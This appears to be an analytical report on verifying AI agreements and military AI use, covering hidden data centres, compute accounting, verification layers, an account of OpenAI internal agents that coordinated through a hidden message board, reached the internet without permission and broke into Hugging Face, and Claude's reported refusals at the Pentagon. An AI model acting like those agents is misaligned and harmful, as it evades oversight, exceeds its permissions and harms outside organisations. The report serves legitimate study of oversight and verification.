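A data centre turns nearly all its electricity into heat, so a large one needs conspicuous cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten calculate that 10,000 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, draw about 10 megawatts. The chips would fit in a building of roughly 2,000 square metres, but it would need cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. Only 3% of American commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of towers beside such a small building would stand out in a satellite image.

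Smaller sites look ordinary. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container cooled by standard air-conditioning units.

The evidence for a limit of about 10 megawatts comes from one test of a program that looks for data centres in satellite images. The program recognised every data centre above that size in the sample and missed all four smaller ones. Four misses are weak evidence, because a method that found half of all small sites would still miss all four about 6% of the time. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

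Electricity records have a similar limit. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. If a test wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary data centres, investigators would have to follow up 3 to 13 false leads above 10 megawatts, or 100 to 300 above 0.1 megawatts. A site that draws 0.1 megawatts also resembles a medium-sized business, of which there are millions.

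A search that finds nothing is therefore much stronger evidence against a large hidden site than against a small one. An analyst who starts with a 20% estimate that a hidden site exists should lower it to about 2% after an empty search that had a 90% chance of finding the site, but only to about 18% if that chance was 10%.

Satellites can photograph a site without the host's permission. Aircraft and drones give a closer view, but the host can close its airspace, and investigators can't get electricity records without help from the power company. A host that conceals a site makes all of this harder. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could fully rule out a hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though one at the upper end would be difficult to hide.

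Sites near the limit of detection could still carry out training runs large enough to break some proposed AI agreements. Four of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training runs above a set size, with limits of 10²⁴, 10²⁵ and, in two cases, 10²⁷ operations. If each H100 has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieves 40% of that in practice, 10,000 of them would do about 3 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days. A site that size could reach 10²⁵ in a month but would take nearly eight years to reach 10²⁷. A site with 1,000 H100s, which satellites might well miss, could reach 10²⁴ in a month.

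Running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. In the FlashProve tests, eight H100s could run a model with 400 billion weights. At one kilowatt each, they would draw about as much power as an electric shower, so outsiders have almost no chance of finding a single copy of a secretly trained or stolen model from its power use or heat.

### Hidden work in a known data centre

A company can run an undeclared model in a known data centre, where satellite images and chip counts won't reveal anything unusual. The evaluator therefore has to establish that the declared work accounts for all the computing the site did, which specialists call compute accounting. The company keeps a record of what its chips did, the evaluator checks the record, and the two then work out whether enough chip-hours are unaccounted for to allow a violation.

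Small gaps in this record can hide a lot of computation. If a company accounts for 95% of the time on 100,000 chips, the missing 5% equals 5,000 chips running continuously.

Power meters can help account for a developer's computing, but they leave a wide margin for hidden work. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculate from tests on Nvidia's A100 chips that a meter alone can't rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times a machine's declared capacity. Under the strictest conditions they consider, that figure falls to 0.059.

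Network traffic gives some idea of what chips are being used for, because chips that train a model together have to exchange far more data than chips that send text to users. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group but only a slow one to the outside. Each group could still answer questions but couldn't contribute efficiently to a large training run. Inspectors would need physical access to set this up, and they still couldn't tell which model was answering, since an undeclared model's replies need no more bandwidth than a declared one's.

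A company's published rules may differ in how far they cover its internal models. Not For Private Gain (2026), which campaigned against OpenAI's restructuring as a more commercial company, compares two of OpenAI's safety documents. The Preparedness Framework applies to models that OpenAI uses internally. The newer Frontier Governance Framework, written to comply with Californian and European rules, applies largely to models in use outside the company. The newer framework has clearer legal force, because OpenAI risks penalties under Californian law for breaking it, but it imposes weaker duties on internal models.

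### People who know

An insider can reveal what satellites and meters cannot, such as a model's name, its purpose and who uses it. Pasechnik revealed this kind of information about the Soviet biological weapons programme when he defected. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes fairly simple and ready to use, but are unsure how well the programmes would work, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

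Suppose each person who knows about a secret model has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. If 500 people know, the chance that at least one reports it that year is over 99%. With 50 people it is 39%, and with 10 it is about 10%. In practice, their decisions aren't independent. Choosing people for their loyalty lowers the chance for all of them at once, and a dismissal like those at OpenAI in October 2026 might do the same.

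Insiders also have to understand what they are seeing. Staff may know that a model exists without knowing that their employer should have declared it, or they may notice strange behaviour and mistake it for a minor fault.

Outsiders can sometimes detect secret work by noticing what specialists stop doing. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission and inferred that the work had become secret. Two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed would monitor where AI researchers work. Such monitoring could point to a secret project, but it wouldn't show how far the project had progressed. AI companies already keep much of their research private, so a lack of publications is weaker evidence than it was in 1942.

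### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues combine these methods into six layers for checking compliance with an international agreement. Their report covers only work that uses thousands of chips for several months. The table adapts their assessment and adds whether each layer needs the host's consent.

| Layer | How it would work | Host's consent | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chips record traces of their own work for confidential analysis | Needed | Early versions exist, but a determined state could probably defeat them |
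| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted compare the traffic between chips with the declared work | Needed | Needs research, and the strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analogue sensors | Power readings and reruns show whether the declared work adds up to the total | Needed | Needs research and secure computers for the reruns |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through a confidential channel | Needed for an official channel, though individuals can act without it | Ready |
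| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Needed | Mostly ready |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepted communications and computer access | Not needed | Already exists |

Baker and colleagues describe the layers as largely independent, so that one can catch what another misses. If three layers each catch a violation half the time, all three miss it 12.5% of the time when they fail independently, but could miss it 50% of the time when they share the same weakness.

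Some of these layers seem to share weaknesses. Whistleblower programmes, interviews and informants depend on someone inside who is willing to talk or bad at lying. The chip features, taps and sensors have to keep working in a building that the host controls. They also can't monitor a chip that inspectors haven't found, so finding a hidden cluster still depends on tracking where chips go. Intelligence agencies could help by intercepting communications or obtaining purchase records, neither of which requires a cooperative insider.

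A cheater will look for the weakest check, so the overall chance of catching a violation is roughly the chance that this check catches it, as Baker and colleagues point out. Suppose inspectors would catch a false declaration 95% of the time, undeclared work in a known data centre 80%, and a hidden cluster 30%. A state that wants to cheat will build a hidden cluster, and catching 99% of false declarations instead of 95% won't change its choice. The rule is approximate, because a hidden cluster might cost too much, or the state might combine several small violations.

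Koopmanschap and Barten expect hidden clusters to become the weak point as training a dangerous model takes fewer chips. They found that existing proposals focus more on monitoring known sites than on finding unknown ones. They don't conclude from this that researchers should put most of their effort into detection, because progress there may be harder. If inspectors could track every new chip from the factory, they would need to search for hidden stocks only once, when the agreement began.

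The two verification reports broadly agree about which methods are ready. Baker and colleagues say that whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence work need relatively little preparation, but that a state could probably evade the technical layers until research progresses substantially. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart judged that inspectors could start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras immediately, but that the vast majority of the methods they reviewed needed years of research. They thought engineers could design and test one device, a secure processor attached to each AI chip, in less than two years. That time has now passed, and in July 2026 Koopmanschap and Barten still described the methods for tracking and monitoring chips as unfinished.

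Scher and Thiergart still think that states could verify many agreements soon, given enough political will and some participation from the countries under inspection. Their view is more convincing for known sites than for hidden ones, because physical access can replace missing technology only if inspectors know which building to enter.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, an undeclared model became known because it harmed another company. The break-in at Hugging Face was carried out mostly by an internal OpenAI model that was never meant for release. According to OpenAI's technical report, only a small number of its staff used the model, for research. Most of the dates below come from that report and from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The entry for 27 June comes from Not For Private Gain.

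| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An OpenAI agent leaves the first known message for other agents on an internal server |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | OpenAI's responders connect suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation but advise that stopping it isn't required |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity crashes the server, and OpenAI opens a security investigation |
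| 11–13 July | The agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| 19 July | A security alert at OpenAI leads to a new investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its involvement |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company's own monitoring flagged the intrusion, and that the company then used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. Hugging Face recognised the attacker as an autonomous AI system but didn't know which model was behind it, or even whether it was a commercial model with its safeguards broken or one with public weights. Tests that identify a model from its answers would have been hard to use here, because Hugging Face had a record of the attacker's actions but no service to send questions to.

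OpenAI identified the system nine days after the intrusion began and four days after Hugging Face's announcement. The alert on 19 July concerned activity on OpenAI's network, and at first nobody connected it with Hugging Face. The next day, investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in. Hugging Face's evidence included the name of an OpenAI server and the outside account that the agents had used. The two companies had to compare records to make the connection, though Hugging Face might have suspected OpenAI sooner if it had recognised the server name.

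Accounts differ about when OpenAI and Hugging Face first spoke. Satter, Seetharaman and Cai (2026), in the Reuters article *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, put the first contact on or around 20 July, citing Hugging Face's co-founder and three other people. OpenAI says it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but as a customer asking whether the intrusion had affected its own data. Both accounts could be true if the Reuters sources meant the first conversation about OpenAI's agents. OpenAI alleged that the article contained "several inaccuracies" but didn't specify them when asked.

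The delay looks much longer if it starts with the first warning inside OpenAI, in late May, when an internal team saw agents reaching the internet. That was about eight weeks before 20 July. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the investigation in early July didn't know about the message board or understand its significance. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI has acknowledged that its software for monitoring its models' reasoning wasn't running on these evaluations. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that the company also conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

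Most of what the public knows about the missed warnings comes from OpenAI. METR and Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. The signs staff noticed in May and June fell outside that period.

Even a complete list of OpenAI's models from March 2026 would have been out of date by July. METR's study of the strongest internal models at four companies ended that March, and OpenAI began the training runs that led to this model in May and June.

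OpenAI also had trouble establishing where its own models were running. By 23 July, staff had reported shutting down all work that involved this family of internal models. On 29 July, the company found another version still in use, with little traffic, and shut that down too. A list that OpenAI gave an outside evaluator on 23 July would have been honest but incomplete.

The intrusion was unusually easy to notice because the agents took thousands of actions against a company that monitors its own systems closely. A model that wrote code or analysed documents for its developer's staff might never affect an outsider. Other intrusions took longer to become public. Not For Private Gain notes that models from Anthropic and Meta had also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic disclosed its cases, which dated back to April, on 30 July, according to Anadolu Agency. These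 delays probably understate how long detection usually takes, because they exclude incidents that are still undiscovered.

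## Can outsiders tell what AI a military has deployed?

Hugging Face could study the attack on its own computers and compare its records with OpenAI's, but people targeted by a military AI system can rarely do either. Armed forces classify their software, run much of it on closed networks, and don't share logs with their enemies. Outsiders have to infer which AI an army uses from partial evidence, such as a contract, a crashed drone or an anonymous official's account.

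### Why military software is hard to observe

An analyst can count missile launchers in a satellite image, but a change in software may not be visible to a camera. Two drones can have the same motors, camera and warhead even though a pilot flies one by radio and software flies the other. An autonomous weapon is usually defined as one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Many drones don't meet this definition but automate part of an attack. With terminal guidance, for example, a pilot picks the target on a screen and software steers the drone for the last stretch, so the attack can succeed even if jamming cuts the radio link. Someone on the ground would see a drone diving at its target in all of these cases.

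A software update can also change what a weapon does without changing how it looks, so an inspector who examined a drone's software couldn't be sure what the drone would do a few days later.

Some military AI leaves nothing for outsiders to observe. If a language model summarises intercepted messages for an officer, it affects the war only through the officer's decisions, which might have been the same without it.

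Contracts are public more often than software is, but they don't prove use. According to Harris and Cho's briefing for Congress, *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, the US Department of Defense signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four AI companies in July 2025. But by early 2026, Anthropic's Claude was the only model cleared to handle classified information, according to BGR's *Anthropic Rejected The Pentagon's Surveillance Push* (2026). Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, later agreed that the department had been "solely reliant on one model". The Pentagon then cancelled Anthropic's contract but kept using Claude for months.

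### Claude at the Pentagon

Outsiders know more about this deployment than about almost any other military AI deployment, mainly because the two sides went to court. Claude ran in Amazon's Top Secret cloud, and staff reached it through software from the defence contractor Palantir, BGR reports. One such product was Maven, the Pentagon's main platform for organising intelligence. According to a BBC report republished by MyJoyOnline, people familiar with the technology said analysts used Maven to gather satellite images and drone footage, then fed them into Claude and other models for tasks such as identifying possible targets.

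Anthropic's terms barred the military from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts, and on 26 February Anthropic refused. On 3 March, Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply chain risk, which let him exclude it from the department's systems and from its contractors' work on them. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes these dates from the appeals court's opinion, which it quotes at length.

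A question about the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, had already strained the negotiations. The Wall Street Journal reported that American forces had used Claude in the raid. Neither side commented, and DW notes that it isn't clear what Claude did. According to Scientific American, an Anthropic executive had asked Palantir whether the forces had used Claude, and the question alarmed the Pentagon. Anthropic disputes that the question was meant as disapproval of any operation.

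Whatever the executive meant, Anthropic apparently had to ask a contractor how the military was using its model. That is decent evidence that Anthropic couldn't see for itself, partly because the exchange took place before a lawsuit could have given anyone a motive to mislead.

### What the two sides told the court

Anthropic made the same point in two court filings. In March, its head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy, wrote that it "has never had the ability to cause Claude to stop working", as *Anthropic Denies It Could Sabotage AI Tools During War* (2026) reports. Gulf News' *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon's claims about its control over AI technology* (2026) reports that in April, the company told the federal appeals court in Washington in a 96-page filing that it couldn't manipulate Claude once the model was running on classified networks. In the same filing, Anthropic also denied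 having any visibility into the deployed model and argued that the Pentagon could test models before deploying them, according to Axios' *Anthropic*.

All of this came from a party to the case, and outsiders could not inspect the classified network. The government had first argued that Anthropic could alter Claude's safeguards and weights. By the time of the ruling, it had abandoned the claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version after deployment, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The government could presumably inspect its own network and had every reason to keep the claim if it was true. Its decision to drop the claim is therefore much stronger evidence than Anthropic's denial, which the company would probably have made either way.

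The government still had a serious case, which concerned the next version of Claude more than the one already installed. Anthropic admits that it trains restrictions into its models. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the government showed that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had objected to a possible military operation. Officials feared that a refusal during an operation could lead to deaths. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that at the May hearing, Judge Gregory Katsas set aside the kill switch argument and said the department still had an "unpredictable" model that would soon need replacing.

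On 25 September, the court ruled for the government by two votes to one. Katsas wrote that the department couldn't use AI systems that stay "trapped in amber", so Anthropic would keep shaping Claude as it trained each new version. The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions but held that the law doesn't require a bad motive. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law covered deception and sabotage, and that Anthropic had been open about its restrictions.

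Pre-deployment testing addresses only part of the government's worry. Testers can find refusals that happen often, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that Anthropic had resolved the ones the court cited. But testers would struggle to find a refusal that occurs only in a rare situation, and they would have to repeat their work for each new version. The same limits apply to the models that replaced Claude, since, as Axios points out, opacity isn't unique to Anthropic. By the government's account, the difference was that it trusted Anthropic less than the developers of those models.

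The ruling also gives outsiders limited information about the deployed system, because the court didn't test Claude or establish how often the model refused military requests. According to Steptoe, the court asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable, and resolved doubts about the law in the government's favour because national security was involved.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear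 the case.

### When did the Pentagon stop using Claude?

Outsiders still can't track the phase-out precisely, though that is simpler than determining how Claude behaved. Fox News' *Federal appeals court rejects Anthropic bid to block Pentagon blacklist* (2026) reports that President Trump announced a six-month phase-out for departments such as the Pentagon on 27 February. That period ended in late August. The Pentagon's chief information officer ordered removal within 180 days of 6 March, or by 2 September. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the deadline had become 30 September by the time of the ruling.

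Michael told reporters on 10 September that about 90% of the work had moved to other models, and that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On 5 October, a Pentagon official told the BBC that the department "has ceased the use of Anthropic products". But several people familiar with the matter told the BBC that staff were still using Claude the week before, including in military operations against Iran.

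These accounts are partly compatible. If a tenth of the work remained on 10 September and the deadline was the end of the month, some use in late September would be expected under Michael's own schedule. But the accounts disagree about Maven. Several of the BBC's sources said that Claude's intelligence work ran through Maven, and Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown University, said removal took so long because Claude was deeply integrated into it. If Michael was right, Maven had stopped using Claude well before the end. Some of the sources may have been describing the spring, or Michael may have meant that Maven's default model had changed while some units kept the old one.

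Both sides had reasons to slant their accounts. The government had called the risk urgent, so continued use was embarrassing, and Michael had written the memorandum behind the designation. The BBC's sources included former officials and contractors who specialise in AI, and some may have preferred Claude or known of its use only second-hand.

| Claim | What it rests on | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
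| Officials ordered Claude's removal within 180 days | A written order, described in the court's opinion | An order doesn't show that anyone obeyed it |
| Anthropic couldn't alter the deployed model | Its court filings, and the government's decision to drop the opposite claim | Says nothing about the next version |
| Claude had refused government requests | Government evidence accepted by the court | Anthropic later resolved the refusals |
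| Forces used Claude in the Maduro raid | A newspaper report | Neither side commented, and Claude's role is unknown |
| 90% of the work had moved by 10 September | Michael, on the record | No published figures to check it against |
| Use continued until late September | Unnamed people with knowledge of the Pentagon | How much each of them saw |
| Use had ceased by 5 October | A department spokesperson | No account of how the department checked |

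The department also gave the last claim, in the same words, to the trade publication MeriTalk, which reported it in *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. Both reports rely on the department, so the second shouldn't make a reader more confident in the claim.

To say that use has "ceased" is also to claim that it has stopped throughout a department with millions of staff. Even OpenAI, when shutting down an internal model on its own servers in July, at first missed one version. The Pentagon had asked some contractors to certify that they weren't using Anthropic's products, but according to Mondaq's guide, contractors have no such duty unless a contracting officer directs them in writing. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with a personal Claude subscription at home matched four hours on government systems, but didn't specify whether the work at home was for the department.

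Claude also remains in use elsewhere in the government. Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* (2026) reports that on 27 October Anthropic announced a discount agreement covering federal, state and local agencies. The answer to whether "the US government" uses Claude therefore differs from the answer for the Pentagon.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

In the Pentagon's case, everyone at least agreed on which model was involved. In Libya, investigators identified the weapon but couldn't establish what its software had done.

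The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that carries an explosive charge and dives into its target. In 2020, forces loyal to the Libyan general Khalifa Haftar retreated from Tripoli. A United Nations panel of experts reported in March 2021 that drones, including lethal autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2, had hunted down the retreating convoys. The panel added that these weapons had been programmed to attack without a data connection to an operator, which it called a true "fire, forget and find" capability.

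The panel didn't quite say that a machine had chosen to attack people on its own, although news organisations around the world reported the episode as perhaps the first such attack. The panel's sentence about programming describes what the weapon could do, and its report also says that the convoys were "remotely engaged", which might suggest an operator. The report doesn't give evidence that a Kargu-2 selected a target in any particular attack, or say whether one killed anybody. Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher on drone warfare, went no further than "quite possibly" in the title of his 2021 article about the episode.

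The panel's purpose helps explain the gap. Its job was to monitor an arms embargo, and a Kargu-2 in Libya was a violation whether or not a pilot flew it. Photographs of wreckage were enough to establish the violation, but they couldn't show whether the drone had been operating autonomously, because the model can also be flown by a pilot.

Statements from the manufacturer, STM, don't help much. STM had advertised the drone's autonomous abilities, but in 2021 its chief executive said the drone couldn't select and attack a target unless an operator pressed the button. A company selling drones has reason to exaggerate their autonomy in a brochure and to play it down after a scandal, so STM would probably have made both statements whether or not the drone could attack on its own.

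Better evidence would have been a recording of radio traffic during an attack, the drone's stored data, or an account from the crew that launched it. But even good evidence can leave open the question that matters most to anyone trying to regulate autonomous weapons, which is whether a person or software chose the target. Suppose three explanations start out equally likely: a pilot flew the drone to the end, a pilot chose the target and software finished the attack, or software chose the target. Investigators then learn that the drone kept tracking a moving lorry after jamming had cut its radio link. If that would happen 10% of the time under the first explanation and 80% under each of the others, the probability of the first falls to about 6% and the other two rise to about 47% each. The evidence almost rules out a pilot flying the drone to the end, but it doesn't help distinguish between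 the other two explanations, which differ in whether a pilot or software chose the lorry.

The 10% may also be too low. In Ukraine, both sides fly drones that are piloted through a thin trailing optical fibre, so radio jamming doesn't affect the signal. An investigator who didn't look for the fibre in the wreckage could mistake a piloted drone for an autonomous one.

### Reading China's military journals

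Analysts who study China's armed forces rarely have wreckage to examine, because those forces haven't fought a major war since 1979, but they do have a large professional literature. In March 2026, the American research organisation RAND published a study of Chinese military AI based on more than 100 articles in 16 journals.

Articles like these are good evidence of what officers and engineers want and what frustrates them. The complaints are often more informative than the wishes, since an official publication has little reason to invent weaknesses in its own army. But an author who complains that the army lacks good training data may be asking for a bigger budget, and the army may have fixed the problem by the time the article appears.

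The journals are much weaker evidence of what units have in service. An engineer can publish an algorithm for coordinating a drone swarm years before anyone builds the swarm, or even if nobody ever does. Censors are also most likely to keep the most advanced working systems out of print. An analyst who ranked armies by their AI publications would repeat the mistake that experts made about Russia in 2022, and would have even less to count than they did.

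Purchase records are slightly better evidence of what a military has deployed. In *Harnessed Lightning*, Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy (2021) examined 343 AI-related contracts from the Chinese military's published procurement records for 2020. The contracts showed what kinds of systems the military was buying, and the researchers estimated that it spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. Secret purchases wouldn't appear in such records, and the military may not use a system after it is delivered.

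One way to judge the method is to apply it to the United States. A Chinese analyst who read only American publications would have known by June 2024 that Claude was on classified networks, because Anthropic announced it, and by July 2025 that the Pentagon was paying for more. But without leaks and a lawsuit, the analyst wouldn't have known about the reported use in Venezuela, the refusals or the slipping deadlines. China's press and courts are much less likely to expose anything comparable, so the lack of similar stories about Chinese systems is weak evidence that no similar problems exist.

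### What each kind of evidence can distinguish

The table ranks six kinds of evidence by how much they can reveal about which AI is in use and what it does. The order is a judgement and assumes the AI is part of a weapon that outsiders might see in action.

| Rank | Evidence | What it can distinguish | What it usually can't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Insiders | Which system is in use, who uses it, and whether a person makes the decisions | An honest, well-placed source from a mistaken or self-interested one |
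| 2 | Wreckage | One model of weapon from another, a radio link from a fibre, and sometimes software versions | The mode the weapon was in when it attacked |
| 3 | Battlefield behaviour | A weapon that needs a constant link from one that doesn't | Target selection by a person from target selection by software |
| 4 | Contracts | Which supplier sold what to which service | Heavy use from none |
| 5 | Publications | Aims, worries and areas of research | A plan from a working system |
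| 6 | Budgets | A high priority from a low one | One AI system from another |

Insiders rank first because only they can describe the human part of the system. Their accounts are also the hardest to check, so a single anonymous source deserves less weight than wreckage that several laboratories can examine. The best results come from pairing sources that each supply what the other lacks. For example, a crew member's claim that a drone chose its own targets would be far more convincing if the wreckage had no radio receiver.

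The second and third rows don't apply to software like Claude, because it leaves no wreckage to examine and an air strike looks the same whichever model wrote the briefing. Contracts then rank second. Most of what the public learned about Claude came from insiders and from court documents, which exist only because the supplier sued its customer.

### Verifying limits on autonomous weapons

Anthropic had tried to limit autonomous weapons through its contract. Without a view of the classified network, it could not have known whether the military was complying, except where the model refused a request. Fox News reports that the Pentagon's spokesman said in February that the department had no interest in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. Outsiders can't check that either, and a treaty between rival states would need a better way to verify compliance.

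Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, proposed sealed records of each attack. In outline, the method would work like this:

1. The control station records what the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls, the command to attack and the time.
2. Software computes a hash of the record, the same kind of short fingerprint that can identify a model's weights.
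3. The state promptly sends the hash to a treaty organisation and keeps the record itself secret.
4. If someone later alleges that a weapon attacked on its own, the organisation asks for that record and checks it against the hash.

The state can't rewrite the record after an accusation, because the record would no longer match its hash. The state also reveals nothing about attacks that nobody questions.

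The hashes show that the records are unaltered, but a state could still leave some attacks out of the log. Outsiders could check for this by asking for the records of attacks they had documented independently, for instance from videos and wreckage. If a state had left out 5% of its attacks, investigators who asked for 40 records would have an 87% chance of finding at least one missing. This assumes that the 40 attacks are typical and that investigators can tell whose weapon made each one, which is often difficult in a war. A state would also try hardest to hide the attacks that left no witnesses.

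A state could also forge a record before hashing it, by filming an operator who only appeared to control the weapon. Secure hardware could sign a record of which software the weapon had loaded, but the state would own that hardware.

Even an accurate log may not settle whether a person was meaningfully in control. In April 2024, the Israeli magazine +972 quoted unnamed intelligence officers who said they had spent about 20 seconds approving each target suggested by an AI system called Lavender. The Israeli military disputed the report. A log would record how long the officer took and that they approved the target, but the parties to a treaty would still have to agree on whether that counted as meaningful control. They would face the same question if an operator launched a drone towards an area and it lost its communications link before finding a target.

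Many governments would object to disclosing records of attacks, because the records show how well a weapon's sensors work and could become evidence in a war crimes trial. The state with the most to hide would have the strongest reason to refuse, and it could cite military secrecy, much as AI companies cite trade secrets.

Scharre and Lamberth (*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, 2022) consider several other approaches, including intrusive inspections and limits on what a weapon looks like or visibly does. Inspectors could read a weapon's code, but the owner could install different code after they left. Physical limits are harder to reverse. For example, a treaty might ban small attack drones that have no radio or fibre link, since no one could pilot them remotely, and an inspector could check for the link by opening the drone.

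A ban on drones without a radio link would catch only the most blatant cases, because a drone with a working radio can still choose its own targets. It would also ban what armies currently want most from autonomy, which is the ability to operate without that link. Jamming in Ukraine has made drones that depend on a radio link unreliable, and a military that has found a way around the jamming is unlikely to give it up to make inspections easier.
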